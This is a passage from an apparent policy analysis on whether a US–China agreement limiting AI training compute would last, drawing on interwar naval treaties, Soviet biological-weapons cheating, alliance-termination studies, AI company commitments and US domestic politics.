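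Lupu and Poast conclude that states use these pacts to show other governments that a rivalry is over, so that those governments can trade or ally with both sides. Their study explains which states sign but does not measure compliance. If many signatories had already stopped competing, the peace that followed is weak evidence about a pact between states that are still rivals, as the United States and China are in AI.

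States have also signed non-aggression pacts in the middle of a rivalry, often in bad faith. Only 29 of the 137 agreements have "non-aggression" in their titles, and 22 of those date from 1925 to 1941. The Soviet Union signed twelve of the 22, and Nazi Germany signed six. Poland had non-aggression agreements with both. Its leader, Józef Piłsudski, accepted the 1934 declaration with Germany to gain time, though he doubted the peace would last five years. Germany invaded Poland in September 1939, and the Soviet Union followed sixteen days later. A country that is behind in AI could also sign an agreement to gain time, holding its rival back while it caught up.

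### The naval treaties of Washington and London

The interwar naval treaties are a better precedent for a limit on AI training, because they restricted how much of a military technology each rival could build. After the First World War, the United States, Britain and Japan were planning expensive new battleships. In February 1922 they signed the Washington Naval Treaty with France and Italy. It capped the total tonnage of capital ships (battleships and battlecruisers) at 525,000 tons each for the United States and Britain, 315,000 for Japan, and 175,000 each for France and Italy. No new capital ship could exceed 35,000 tons or carry guns larger than 16 inches. The parties agreed to scrap dozens of ships, some still under construction, and to build no new capital ships for ten years, with a few exceptions.

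The treaty provided no inspectors, and each government told the others which ships it was building. False reports about whole battleships would have been hard to sustain, since construction took years in shipyards that foreign naval attachés could watch. A navy that discovered a breach would have had time to start building its own ships before the illegal ship was ready to fight.

The United States, Britain and Japan kept to the main restriction of the interwar naval treaties and began no new battleships from 1923 to the end of 1936. In that time Japan conquered Manchuria and left the League of Nations, and its relations with the other two steadily worsened. This is the best historical evidence that rivals can restrain themselves in building a technology that matters to their security.

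Competition continued in the types of ships whose numbers the treaty did not limit. It limited each cruiser to 10,000 tons but not how many a navy could have, so navies built many of about that size. A 1927 conference in Geneva failed to agree on further limits. The London Naval Treaty of 1930 then capped the total tonnage of cruisers, destroyers and submarines for the United States, Britain and Japan, and extended the pause in battleship construction to 1936. France and Italy did not accept the new caps. Because they remained free to build more of these ships, the treaty let a party exceed its own limits if construction by a country outside the caps threatened its security.

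A compute threshold would likewise push competition elsewhere. Finke notes that capping the computation used in training would not halt AI progress, because better data and algorithms would keep improving the models. The cap would have to be lowered, or cover more, to keep having the same effect.

Governments cheated on the naval treaties where violations were hard to see. Some Japanese and Italian cruisers exceeded the 10,000-ton limit by more than a thousand tons, an excess that an observer could not easily measure. Italy also began two battleships in 1934 that ended up thousands of tons over the battleship limit. These breaches gave small advantages and did not end the treaties.

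Japan lawfully ended the naval limits. Many of its naval officers had resented the Washington ratio, which gave Japan three tons for every five that the United States or Britain had, and by 1934 they had the upper hand in Tokyo. The treaty allowed any party to end it from the end of 1936 by giving two years' notice, without stating a reason. Japan gave notice in December 1934 and asked for equality. The other powers refused, and Japan walked out of a new conference in London in January 1936. The United States, Britain and France signed a weaker treaty that March, but it lapsed when war came in 1939.

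The Washington limits expired for everyone on 31 December 1936. Britain laid down two battleships the next day. In November 1937 Japan began the *Yamato*, which was nearly twice the old maximum size and carried 18-inch guns. The treaty had delayed this building race by about fifteen years and given two years' warning of its return, although the rivalry remained.

### The Soviet biological weapons programme

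The Biological Weapons Convention failed in the opposite way. No state has ever withdrawn from it, but the Soviet Union, a founding member, violated it on an enormous scale. The Convention bans developing, producing and stockpiling biological weapons. It opened for signature in 1972 and took effect in 1975, with the Soviet Union, the United States and Britain as its depositary governments.

Soviet leaders expanded their biological weapons programme soon after signing the Biological Weapons Convention. In the early 1970s they created Biopreparat, which secretly developed weapons under the cover of a civilian pharmaceutical enterprise. The wider programme eventually employed tens of thousands of people, who worked on diseases including anthrax, plague and smallpox.

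The Convention gave other states few ways to detect a breach. It has no inspectors, and states can take their suspicions to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In April 1979 anthrax escaped from a military laboratory in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed contaminated meat. The United States voiced its suspicions the following year but could not prove them, and some Western scientists found the Soviet explanation plausible.

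The proof came from insiders. Vladimir Pasechnik, who directed a Biopreparat institute, defected to Britain in 1989 and described the programme. In 1992 Boris Yeltsin, then Russia's president, admitted that it had existed. The breach had lasted for the Convention's first seventeen years. The admission did not permanently settle the matter, and Finke records that the United States and Russia still accuse each other of violating the Convention.

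The Soviet Union could have left lawfully on three months' notice, but withdrawal would have revealed its intentions and might have led the United States to restart the programme that President Nixon had ended in 1969. By staying, the Soviet Union kept its weapons while its main rival went without. An easy exit therefore does not prevent cheating when a state can cheat undetected and wants others to keep complying. A government secretly exceeding a training limit would have the same reason to stay.

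### Promises by AI companies

Some companies' promises about AI are old enough to check. In 2023 and 2024, sixteen companies accepted eight voluntary commitments to the White House, on matters such as safety testing, information sharing and security. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) turned these into 30 yes-or-no questions. Two researchers separately answered every question for every company, using only what the company itself had published by the end of 2024. They agreed on 76% of the 480 answers and settled the rest with their colleagues.

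Companies scored 53% on average, ranging from 13% for Apple to 83% for OpenAI. They did well on promises that required little of them. All sixteen reported what their models could do, which also helps sell the models. Most got full marks for labelling AI-generated sound and images, in many cases because they made no models that produce either. The average for protecting model weights (the files that contain a trained model) was 17%, and eleven companies scored zero. Only OpenAI and Anthropic showed that they shared non-public information with the government.

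Wang and colleagues gave a zero when they found no public evidence, so a company that kept its promise quietly scored the same as one that broke it. This matters most for security, where companies have good reasons to publish little. A point also did not show that the promise had changed what the company did, because the company might have done the same without it. The 53% measures disclosure at least as much as compliance, so comparing it with the alliance figures as if it were a fulfilment rate would be a mistake.

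The companies that signed the Seoul commitments of May 2024 made a promise that is easier to check. They agreed to publish a safety framework stating which risks they would consider intolerable and what they would do as a model approached those risks. By late 2025, eight of the 20 signatories, including all three Chinese companies, had not published one, according to *Frontier Safety Policies for AI Emergency Preparedness in China* (2025). Only 60% had therefore kept a promise that required no more than publishing a document.

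The twelve published frameworks commit companies to little. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) scored them on 65 criteria adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. The median was 18%, and scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic. A company that adopted the best practices from all twelve would have scored 54%, so an impossible standard does not fully explain the low scores. Under many frameworks, a company "may consider" a step such as pausing development. Under several, companies judge risk relative to what competitors are doing, which resembles the London treaty's clause letting a party exceed its limits if an outsider built more. Stelling and colleagues also found that some companies had weakened their commitments in later versions without a clear justification.

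These scores show what companies have promised, not whether they keep those promises. *Third-party compliance reviews for frontier AI safety frameworks* (2025) observes that outsiders often cannot tell whether a company follows its own framework, and notes that Anthropic and G42 have promised to commission outside reviews.

None of this is strong evidence about how states would behave. The White House commitments were not a bargain in which each rival held back because the others did. Stelling and colleagues also note that California can now fine a large AI developer up to $1 million if it violates its own framework, whereas no authority can fine the United States or China for breaking a treaty. A government can lose far more than a company if a rival cheats, but it also has intelligence services to watch that rival and can retaliate. Some of these differences make states more likely to comply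 and others less likely, so it is unclear whether states would do better or worse than 53% or 60%.

The company record is more useful for judging whether a state could keep its promises. Private companies train most of the leading models, so a government would have to make them comply. If companies do not disclose how they protect their models, their government may not know and could break an agreement without intending to.

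### Does arms control help or mislead?

McBride and Thierer think the comparison with weapons is misleading. They argue that treaties on nuclear and similar weapons had a clear aim, to stop the weapons from spreading and being used, and that other states could monitor the materials because they were scarce, expensive or hard to move. But people disagree about what "safe" AI means, even within one country. Checking compliance would probably require deep access to models, data and code, which no government or company in a competitive race is likely to give a rival. McBride and Thierer also expect other countries to use any limits the United States accepts as a chance to catch up or overtake it.

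Finke finds the comparison useful, within limits. Earlier treaties also restrained technologies that did not yet exist and military advantages that states wanted. The Washington treaty did so with numerical limits on ship size, much as a compute threshold would limit AI models. But Finke points out that an AI limit would mean giving up economic benefits, as environmental treaties do. Governments saved money by cancelling battleships, which earned no income. They would be under more pressure to let companies build an AI model that might be worth billions.

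McBride and Thierer's objection is strong against agreements about how models must behave, because nobody can check behaviour from outside a laboratory. It is weaker against a limit on very large training runs, because these still need big data centres with large power supplies, and a gigawatt-scale site is about as hard to hide as a shipyard. The Soviet case supports their warning that states cheat when their security is at stake. The naval case counts against a general rule, because Japan could not have hidden a new battleship and began none until the limits had expired.

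A training limit falls between the two cases. Rivals can see the building, as they could see a shipyard, but they cannot tell from outside whether the computers are running a permitted job or a forbidden one, just as they could not tell a vaccine plant from a weapons plant in the Soviet Union.

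## Judging the risk from shifts in power

The interwar naval limits ended because Japan, stronger and more ambitious than in 1922, would no longer accept the smaller fleet it had agreed to. This was a power shift, a change in the parties' relative military, economic or AI strength after they sign an agreement. Power shifts also ended many alliances early, and rivals in AI will probably face larger and faster shifts than most allies did.

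### Why allies broke their promises in war

Leeds's *Alliance Reliability in Times of War* examined 143 test cases from 1816 to 1944. Allies kept their promises in about three quarters of them, and the article offers an explanation for the violations in the rest. These were puzzling because formal models of alliances implied that a government should sign only if it expects to comply, since an alliance takes effort and limits the government's freedom of action.

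Leeds gives two reasons a government might sign an alliance treaty and later break it. A government that would suffer little for breaking its word can bluff by signing a treaty it isn't ready to fight for, in the hope that the alliance will deter an attack. Or it may have been sincere when it signed, and something later changed its mind.

If governments sign alliances they don't intend to honor, violations should come mostly from the states that suffer least for breaking them, which Leeds expected to be major powers and non-democracies. If governments change their minds after signing, violations should follow changes in a state's power or in how it makes policy.

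The data supported both. Changes in power and in policymaking strongly predicted violation, and major powers and non-democratic states broke their promises more often than others. But the study includes only about 36 violations, a quarter of its 143 cases, so it is more reliable for identifying which factors matter than for estimating how much each one matters.

An assessor can check for the first kind of risk on the day of signature. The United States and China are both major powers, and China is not a democracy. For an agreement between them, Leeds's findings are a reason to start with an estimate below the two thirds that Chiba and colleagues estimated for alliances in general. The second kind of risk appears only after signature, so the drafter has to provide for it in advance.

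### Alliances that ended early

War tests few alliances, so it matters whether power shifts also end them in peacetime. *Premature Alliance Termination* (Leeds and Savun 2006) covers 304 two-party alliances signed between 1816 and 1989. Only 47 ended as scheduled, and another 33 ended because a member lost its independence. Members violated or abrogated 105 and renegotiated the main obligations of 75. The other 44 were still in force in 2001 or had been replaced by a new alliance with the same obligations.

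For each year of each alliance, Leeds and Savun checked whether either member's share of world power had risen or fallen by more than 10% since signing. An ally that has weakened is less useful and has more to fear from a war, while one that has grown stronger needs less help and may prefer its freedom. The table shows how the risk of each kind of ending changed with this and three other conditions. We converted some of the percentages from their published coefficients.

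| Condition | Any early ending | Violation | Renegotiation |
|---|---|---|---|
| A member's power has changed | +88% | +154% | No clear effect |
| A member has formed a new outside alliance | +226% | +119% | +520% |
| A member faces less outside threat | +62% | No clear effect | +67% |
| One member is a major power and the other is not | −54% | −59% | −46% |

These are changes in the risk at any given time. Suppose an alliance has a 3% chance of ending early in any one year. Its chance of ending early within ten years is then 26%. An 88% increase raises the yearly risk to 5.6% and the ten-year risk to 44%.

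Leeds and Savun's 2007 article *Terminating Alliances* also finds that changes in power make opportunistic abrogation more likely. The result for power held when Leeds and Savun moved the threshold anywhere between 5% and 30%. The result for outside threat did not hold up as well, and they consider the 226% figure misleading because some states look for a new ally when they already want to leave the old one.

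In the first row, allies became more likely to break the treaty when power shifted, but not clearly more likely to agree on new terms. The difference between those two estimates could be due to chance. Even so, the results give drafters no reason to expect that parties will adjust a treaty on their own after power shifts.

Applying this to AI takes some care because Leeds and Savun left out alliances with more than two members and pacts that promised only non-aggression. Those pacts are the most like a limit on AI training. Their index of power also predates modern AI. But their explanation for the effect, that governments reconsider a treaty when its value to them changes, applies to any agreement without an outside enforcer.

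### The commitment problem

The usual explanation for why the parties don't simply renegotiate is the commitment problem, which Fearon (1995) and Powell (2006) developed to explain wars that leave both sides worse off. A state that expects to grow stronger can promise not to exploit its strength, but nobody can hold it to that promise once it is strong. Its rival knows this and may act before the balance of power shifts.

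Suppose two states divide something worth 100 in every period. The declining state could secure 50 a period by fighting now, but only 30 a period if it waits one period. The rising state can offer it all 100 this period, but cannot credibly promise more than 30 a period afterwards. If each period counts for 90% as much as the one before, waiting is worth the same as a steady 37 a period, so the declining state fights.

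If the declining state's position instead falls from 50 to 45, the same offer makes waiting worth 50.5, so the state accepts. The rising state could even keep the peace through a fall from 50 to 30 if it happened in four equal steps, because the offer needed at each step would be less than 100. A large, sudden shift is therefore much more dangerous than a large, gradual one.

Benson and Smith (2021), in *Commitment Problems in Alliance Formation*, apply this reasoning to new alliances, which can suddenly strengthen their members, and ask why rivals so rarely attack to prevent them. In their model, the allies can compensate the rival in advance. The allies often do better by making the alliance weaker or slower to take effect, so that the compensation is enough to keep the rival from attacking.

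Their main example is German unification in 1990, which brought the former East Germany into NATO. The Soviet Union accepted this in return for concessions that included large loans. Limits on the number of NATO troops and a timetable for Soviet withdrawal also helped. But while the Soviet Union could get the loans immediately, it could not ensure that NATO would show restraint later. Hungary, Poland and the Czech Republic joined NATO in 1999 despite Russian opposition.

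A rival does sometimes act first. Benson and Smith note that many scholars regard China's 1954 attack on islands held by Taiwan as an attempt to block Taiwan's coming alliance with the United States. The attempt failed, and the two governments signed their treaty that December. Under the model, one possible reason such attempts are rare is that a shift fast enough to be worth preventing may be complete before anyone can prevent it.

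In AI, the preventive step would more likely be a secret training run or a sudden withdrawal than a war. A country that is falling behind may break a limit while doing so could still restore its position. A rising country can't convince the leader that it will still accept today's terms once it has caught up.

### When keeping a limit pays

A simple model shows how a power shift can undo a limit that both sides were keeping. Let C be a government's payoff in each period of mutual restraint, and D its payoff in each period of open racing. If the government breaks the limit, it gains an extra G for one period before the other side responds, and both race from then on. The government weights each period δ times as much as the one before, where δ is between 0 and 1.

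A government that always complies gets C + δC + δ²C and so on, which adds up to C/(1 − δ). One that breaks the limit now gets C + G in this period and D in every later one, which adds up to C + G + δD/(1 − δ). Complying is at least as good when:

G ≤ δ/(1 − δ) × (C − D)

The right-hand side is the value of the future restraint that a breach would destroy. If δ is 0.9, δ/(1 − δ) is 9. When C − D is 2, the limit on G is 18, so a breach with a G of 10 brings a net loss. If C − D falls to 1, the limit falls to 9, and the same breach brings a net gain.

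A power shift can cause that fall even if the treaty and the gain from a breach stay the same. A country that has pulled ahead expects to do better in an open race, so its D rises and C − D shrinks. Each party has its own version of the condition, and if any one of them fails, that is enough to end the limit. A longer delay before others detect a breach makes G larger.

Beliefs about the future also matter. If leaders come to believe there is a one-in-ten chance in each period that somebody wins the race permanently, regardless of what they do, the weight on the next period falls from 0.9 to 0.81. With C − D at 2, the ceiling then drops from 18 to about 8.5, and a breach worth 10 becomes worthwhile.

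The model predicts even worse outcomes when everyone can foresee the shift. If both governments know that the limit will collapse in year five, neither can preserve the other's future restraint by complying in year four, so both will break the limit then. The same reasoning applies to year three, and so on back to the present.

None of the naval powers began building a battleship early, even after Japan gave notice that the limits would end. They probably had little to gain, because rivals would have seen the ship being built. A hidden training run could bring a much larger gain, so early collapse is a more serious danger for an AI limit than it was for the naval limits.

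### The balance between the United States and China

The United States leads China in AI models by a matter of months. Earlier in 2026, Finke estimated the lead at around seven months. In late November, Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing's AI ambitions are under threat*, reported that Chinese models could fall as much as nine months behind, and Parekh (2026), in *AI: China's Growing US Tech Eclipse*, described the lead as growing to nine months, from between three and six. These estimates are rough, but the recent reports agree that the gap is widening.

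The gap in computing power is far larger. *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (Cottier and Bye, 2026) uses satellite images of cooling equipment to estimate that a Huawei site in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest AI data centres in China, has the computing power of 81,000 Nvidia H100 chips (90% interval 36,000 to 141,000). Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee, has about 14 times as much. Epoch AI, the research group that published the estimate, projects in its *Huawei Horinger* entry that the Huawei site will reach the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

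Chip production explains much of the difference. *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?* (Somala and Bye, 2026) estimates that Huawei will produce roughly one twenty-fifth as much total computing power as Nvidia. Huawei is short of the fast memory that AI chips need. That shortage should ease by 2028, but Nvidia's lead in performance per chip is likely to grow. Epoch AI calculates that even if Huawei smuggled in ten times its domestic supply of usable memory in 2028, its output would be about 11% of Nvidia's.

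Chinese companies have made up for part of this by renting chips abroad. ServerNews' *Китай обходит санкции США через облака* (2026), citing the *South China Morning Post*, put that rented capacity at the equivalent of one million H100s in 2026, about twelve times the Horinger site's capacity, and forecast 2.8 million by the end of 2027.

That forecast came out in October. A US rule that took effect on 19 November requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*. Parekh adds that in the same month the US government and American AI companies acted against chip smuggling and against Chinese developers training their models on the outputs of American ones.

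A government decision could also shift the balance toward China. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* estimates that exporting three million of Nvidia's H200 chips to China in 2026 would give the country more AI computing power than it could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. *In the AI race with the US, this is the one advantage China has* (Yew and Wen, 2026) argues that China's construction of power plants could help it narrow the gap over a longer period.

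The pace of AI progress also affects how much a lead is worth. In November OpenAI published how well 13 of its models predicted a fixed sample of the company's own code before the models' later training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), written for the evaluation group METR, calculates that the models' prediction error fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and has fallen by about 0.156 a year since. A nine-month lead therefore meant an error about 0.017 lower at the old pace and means one about 0.117 lower at the new pace, a difference about seven times as large.

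The new pace may not last. In *gw's Shortform*, on the forum LessWrong, gw (2026) attributes much of the jump to OpenAI catching up after failing for two years to scale up this stage of training. If so, the jump is partly a one-off. The figures also come from a single company and don't measure how quickly Chinese models are improving.

Despite these doubts, the comparison with alliances is worrying because power may shift faster in AI. Leeds and Savun found that risk rose markedly once a member's share of power had moved by 10%, a change that could take years. A single licensing rule has put at risk most of the computing power that Chinese companies were expected to use. A drafter should assume that the balance of power at signing will be out of date within a year or two.

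### Whether a large lead helps

A large lead could make an agreement easier to keep. The leader can slow down with less risk, because a rival that cheats will take longer to overtake it. Six months of hidden cheating would erase only two thirds of a nine-month lead. The follower has good reason to want a limit if it expects to lose an open race.

The alliance record offers some support for the idea that unequal partners can strike lasting bargains. Alliances between a major power and a minor one were 59% less likely to end in violation than alliances between equals. Leeds and Savun explain this with Morrow's argument that the stronger state in such alliances provides security and the weaker one gives something else in return. But China is a major power too, and it is a rival of the United States rather than a state seeking American protection, so the finding doesn't show that unequal rivals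 will strike lasting bargains.

A large lead could make an agreement harder to reach, because a government that expects to win the race has less to gain from stopping it. McBride and Thierer warn that other countries would use American restraint to catch up, and American officials will find that warning more persuasive when they have a bigger lead to lose. The follower may also refuse, because a limit signed now could lock in its inferiority, as Japanese officers thought the Washington Naval Treaty's ratio did.

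The compliance condition helps to assess these arguments. In the table below, δ is 0.9 and a breach is worth 10 to either side. When the leader pulls ahead, racing becomes more attractive to it and less attractive to the follower.

| Situation | Leader's C − D | Leader's ceiling | Follower's C − D | Follower's ceiling | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Even race | 2 | 18 | 2 | 18 | Both comply |
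| Leader pulls ahead | 1 | 9 | 3 | 27 | Leader breaks the limit |
| Follower also gives the leader 0.5 a period | 1.5 | 13.5 | 2.5 | 22.5 | Both comply |

The follower in the second row would comply even if it valued the limit far less, so it can offer the leader something in return, such as a trade concession that ends if the limit does. A large lead therefore makes an agreement on equal terms harder to reach but can leave room for one on unequal terms.

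The stability of the lead probably matters more than its size. If both governments expect the gap to persist, they can set terms to fit it, but if they expect it to close, the leader will worry that the follower will eventually no longer need the agreement. Epoch AI projects that the American advantage in computing power will last until at least 2028, so the next two years may be a better time to negotiate than the years after.

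### Terms that absorb a power shift

Ratios, the oldest such term, let every party's allowance grow together but fix the relative positions that a power shift changes. The Washington ratio lasted for almost fifteen years, which is strong evidence that rivals can live with unequal limits for a time. The London treaty of 1930 gave Japan higher ratios, with equality in submarines and about 70% of the American tonnage in destroyers and light cruisers, but this satisfied Japan for only four years.

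A ratio based on today's computing power would give the United States many times China's allowance, and China would be very unlikely to accept it. An equal ceiling would constrain the United States more than China, although it sounds fairer. For example, a ceiling of 200,000 H100-equivalents per site would require deep cuts at Colossus 2 in the United States, whereas Horinger in China would still be below it in early 2028. A schedule that started with unequal allowances and moved towards equal ones would spread the burden better, though no alliance study has tested one.

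Scheduled revision has better statistical support. Alliances with a stated term were 168% more likely to end in renegotiation, although they were no less likely to end in violation. Renegotiation produced a weaker agreement in 39 of the 75 cases, and there is little research on what makes it succeed. Chen (2016) observes in *Holding Hands While Parting Ways* that few scholars have asked why allies amend their obligations. But because power shifts did not clearly lead allies to renegotiate, it is safer to put a revision date in the treaty. For a US–China limit, the first revision should come before 2028.

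A revision could also begin when AI capabilities reach an agreed level. *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), from OpenAI, proposes that developers compare their models by how well they predict text and use the results to inform shared safety standards. Anthropic's reply, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026), argues that this measure misses much of what makes models capable and is easy to game. These faults would be serious if the measure were used to set a limit, but they matter less if it only triggers a meeting of the parties. A false alarm would then lead only to an unnecessary meeting, though a party could still game the measure to avoid one.

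Drafters can also slow the shift in power itself. Benson and Smith's model supports limiting how much power changes and how fast, and the German settlement of 1990 included both limits. For AI, this would mean capping the computing capacity each side may add in a year, so that neither gains too much before the other can respond. The idea is promising but not established, because the evidence is one formal model and one negotiation.

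Shared benefits have the largest measured effect on violation. Alliances that included cooperation on other matters, such as trade or territorial settlements, were 62% less likely to end in violation. Leeds and Savun acknowledge that they cannot separate the effect of these terms from the circumstances that lead states to choose them. Friendly states may agree on more things, so an assessor should expect a smaller effect between rivals.

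The choice of benefit also matters, because some benefits themselves shift power. The United States could offer China chips in return for restraint, but it could not take them back after a breach, and by then China would be stronger. Rented access to chips in other countries is safer to offer, since the United States can withdraw it within weeks. The November rule now makes much of that access depend on American licences, which the United States could grant for as long as China kept to a limit.

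## Judging the risk from domestic political change

An American president who licenses chips to China in return for restraint cannot guarantee that the next president will renew the licences. The deal could fail because a leader with different supporters had taken over one of the governments, even if the balance of power was the same as when the two countries made it.

Many treaties survive domestic political change. West Germany joined NATO in 1955 under Konrad Adenauer, a Christian Democrat, over the objections of the Social Democrats. The Social Democrats accepted membership in 1960 and kept it when they took over the government in 1969.

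### Why a treaty can outlive its coalition

The political scientist Michaela Mattes, who has studied domestic political change with Leeds, explains in *Why U.S. Foreign Policy Is More Consistent Than Is Generally Assumed* (2023) that successive democratic governments tend to share supporters. A leader who needs half the voters will usually depend on some of the same people as the previous leader, whereas two rulers who each need 5% of the population may have no supporters in common. If coalitions formed at random, a new coalition of half the population would include, on average, half of the old one's members, while a coalition of 5% would include only 5% of them.

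Leaders who do want a change may also be unable to get it. As president of the Philippines, Rodrigo Duterte announced that he would move the country away from the United States and towards China, but the American alliance survived, partly because Philippine officials were so used to working within it. In South Africa, a court ruled that the government could not leave the International Criminal Court without parliament's approval, and the country is still a member. President Trump criticized NATO throughout his first term but never withdrew the United States from it, and Congress voted overwhelmingly to support the alliance.

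The argument about shared supporters is weaker than it looks for the United States. Two coalitions that each include 51% of voters need to have only 2% of voters in common, and the overlap can shrink towards that minimum when few voters switch sides. Mattes warns that in a polarised country a new government may undo a policy simply because the other side made it.

### When a leader with different supporters takes over

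To test these ideas, researchers had to distinguish new leaders who bring in new supporters from those who do not. *Measuring change in source of leader support* (Mattes, Leeds and Matsumura, 2016) describes a dataset that marks each new leader whose main support comes from different social groups than the predecessor's. It covers 2,412 leaders in 169 countries from 1919 to 2008, according to Rice University's *New data provides insight into foreign-policy changes during leadership transition* (2016). The distinction matters because many new leaders do not bring a new coalition. When Olaf Scholz succeeded Angela Merkel in Germany in 2021, the Social Democrats had belonged to both governments, so Mattes expected little change in foreign policy.

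*Interests, Institutions, and the Reliability of International Commitments* (Leeds, Mattes and Vogel 2009) used an early version of this information to study alliances between two states from 1919 to 2001. A change in the groups supporting a leader made non-democracies more likely to abrogate an alliance before its scheduled end, but had no such effect in democracies.

Leeds and Savun measured a bigger change, to the political system itself. They compared each ally's scores on 11-point scales of democracy and autocracy with its scores when it signed. If either ally had moved by at least two points, the risk of an early ending was 53% higher, and their coefficients imply a 76% higher risk of violation. Both figures are well below the 88% and 154% they found for power shifts.

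Alliances may be an unusually stable part of foreign policy. Leeds and Mattes (2022), in *Domestic Interests, Democracy, and Foreign Policy Change*, also examined UN General Assembly votes, economic sanctions and trade. Policy was more likely to change when a leader with different supporters took office, although for sanctions this pattern appeared only when they excluded the United States, which rarely changes its sanctions. After such a change in leadership, democracies' policies were at least as stable as those of other states, and often more stable. Democracies were not more stable on trade, where a change in the leader's supporters made policy change more likely in both groups.

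Trade deals are probably a better guide than alliances to whether an AI limit would survive an election. Mattes notes that the winners and losers from a trade deal are easy to identify and care a great deal about it. An AI limit would also take income from identifiable companies, and presidents have so far made most American AI policy by executive order, without needing Congress. Nobody has tested the comparison, but a drafter should not assume that an AI limit will survive an election just because alliances usually do.

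### The dispute over democracies

Researchers have argued for thirty years about whether democracies generally keep their promises better than other states. Gaubatz (1996), in *Democratic states and commitment in international relations*, found that alliances between democracies lasted longer than alliances between non-democracies or mixed pairs. Similarly, Leeds and Savun's coefficient implies that each democratic member lowered the risk of violation by 55%, but only about 21 of their 304 alliances (7%) were between two democracies.

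An alliance can last for decades without being tested, so Gartzke and Gleditsch (2004), in *Regime Type and Commitment*, looked at what allies did in war. They found democracies less likely to come to a partner's aid. They argue that the open politics that should hold leaders to a promise can also bring to power people who never wanted to make it. But democracies make more cautious promises, so judging them mainly by whether they fought can make them look unreliable even when they kept their word. Leeds (2003) took into account what each treaty required and found democracies more reliable.

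Nieman and Gibler (2023), in *Peaceful Neighborhoods and Democratic Differences*, think both sides have overlooked geography. Democracies cluster in regions that have settled their worst territorial disputes, such as Western Europe, and peace may itself have helped them become democratic. In this view, their alliances look reliable because few enemies test them. Gibler and Nieman's 2019 draft used data on how alliances ended between 1920 and 2001. When they modelled a state's political system and its surroundings together, only the surroundings explained reliability. Alliances meant to deter an attack, which states form in dangerous places, were particularly unreliable. In a summary of the research, Nieman and Gibler recall that democratic France abandoned democratic Czechoslovakia in 1938.

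Their argument seriously weakens the claim that democracies are more reliable in general. It is less damaging to the finding that democratic alliances survive a change of coalition, because that finding concerns what happens after a particular event. It also does not readily explain why democracies vote so consistently at the UN, where no ally is asking them to fight, though peaceful surroundings might make those votes more consistent too.

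Democracies are probably no worse than other states at keeping their promises, and their advantage is smaller than the early studies suggested. One party being a democracy is not a reason to raise the durability estimate for a US–China limit, because the two countries are rivals, and Nieman and Gibler found no democratic advantage in dangerous surroundings.

### Two agreements that did not outlive their coalitions

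The Iran nuclear deal of July 2015 had little protection from domestic political change. Iran agreed with the United States, five other powers and the EU to limit its uranium enrichment in return for relief from sanctions. The Obama administration treated the deal as a political commitment, so nobody signed it and the Senate never voted to ratify it. No Republican senator supported it. During the negotiations, 47 Republican senators had warned Iran's leaders in an open letter that the next president could revoke such an agreement "with the stroke of a pen".

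Leaving the Iran nuclear deal was easy for the United States because Congress had not repealed its sanctions, so the president had to keep waiving them every few months. Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) repeatedly reported that Iran was keeping to the limits on its nuclear programme. Trump left anyway in May 2018 and restored the sanctions. Iran stayed within the main limits for about a year after that, then began to exceed them. By April 2021 it was enriching uranium to 60%, above the deal's ceiling of 3.67%.

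Better verification would not have saved the Iran nuclear deal, because it would not have addressed Trump's objections that the deal's limits would expire and that it did not cover Iran's missiles.

The Paris Agreement on climate change, also from 2015, is a binding treaty, but the Obama administration joined it without asking the Senate. To make that possible, American negotiators had "shall" changed to "should" at the last minute in the sentence saying that developed countries take the lead with targets for cutting emissions. Trump announced in June 2017 that the United States would leave. The agreement's exit rules delayed the departure until November 2020, and President Biden rejoined three months later. Trump gave notice again in January 2025, and the United States left again in January 2026.

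The United States was formally a party to the Paris Agreement for almost all of its first nine years. But Trump stopped work on the American target in 2017 and again in 2025, so the agreement constrained federal policy for only about half that time.

These cases cannot show that weak legal form caused the exits, because both agreements also lacked Republican support. A stronger legal form would not have made leaving impossible either. The Senate approved the underlying UN climate convention in 1992, and Trump also ordered withdrawal from it in January 2026. The Senate also approved the 1954 defence treaty with Taiwan, which President Carter ended by giving a year's notice in December 1978. Members of Congress sued, and the Supreme Court dismissed the case.

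Any long agreement is likely to face domestic political change. The White House changed party in 11 of the 19 presidential elections from 1952 to 2024. If future elections follow that rate independently, there is an 82% chance that a president from the other party will take office during an agreement that spans two elections. Leeds suggested in Rice University's *New Rice book* that Brexit and the policy reversals of Trump's first term might be exceptions to democracies' long record of steady policy. The second US withdrawal from the Paris climate agreement makes that harder to believe of the United States.

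### AI policy in Washington and Beijing

American AI policy has already been through one change of coalition. In October 2023 Biden ordered developers to tell the government about any training run above 10²⁶ operations and to share the results of their safety tests. Crossing this compute threshold triggered only a duty to report. Trump revoked the order on returning to office in January 2025, less than fifteen months after Biden signed it. That June the administration renamed the AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, and in July it published an action plan that presented AI as a race to win.

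Trump's own position then shifted without any change of government. On 14 September 2026 he called fears of AI destroying humanity a "hoax" (Associated Press, 2026, *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax'...*). On 4 October he announced a task force on AI under the director of national intelligence (Washington Examiner, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force'...*). In early November he said "I don't mind guardrails", provided they did not leave the country far behind China (Reuters, 2026, *Trump says AI risks can be managed...*). Two weeks later he told foreign leaders that the United States would "oppose any form of robust regulation" (Bloomberg, 2026, *Trump warns against robust regulations...*).

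Studies that compare one leader with the next would miss this. It is a reason to give little weight to a president's statements about AI, whether encouraging or not, until a law or budget reflects them.

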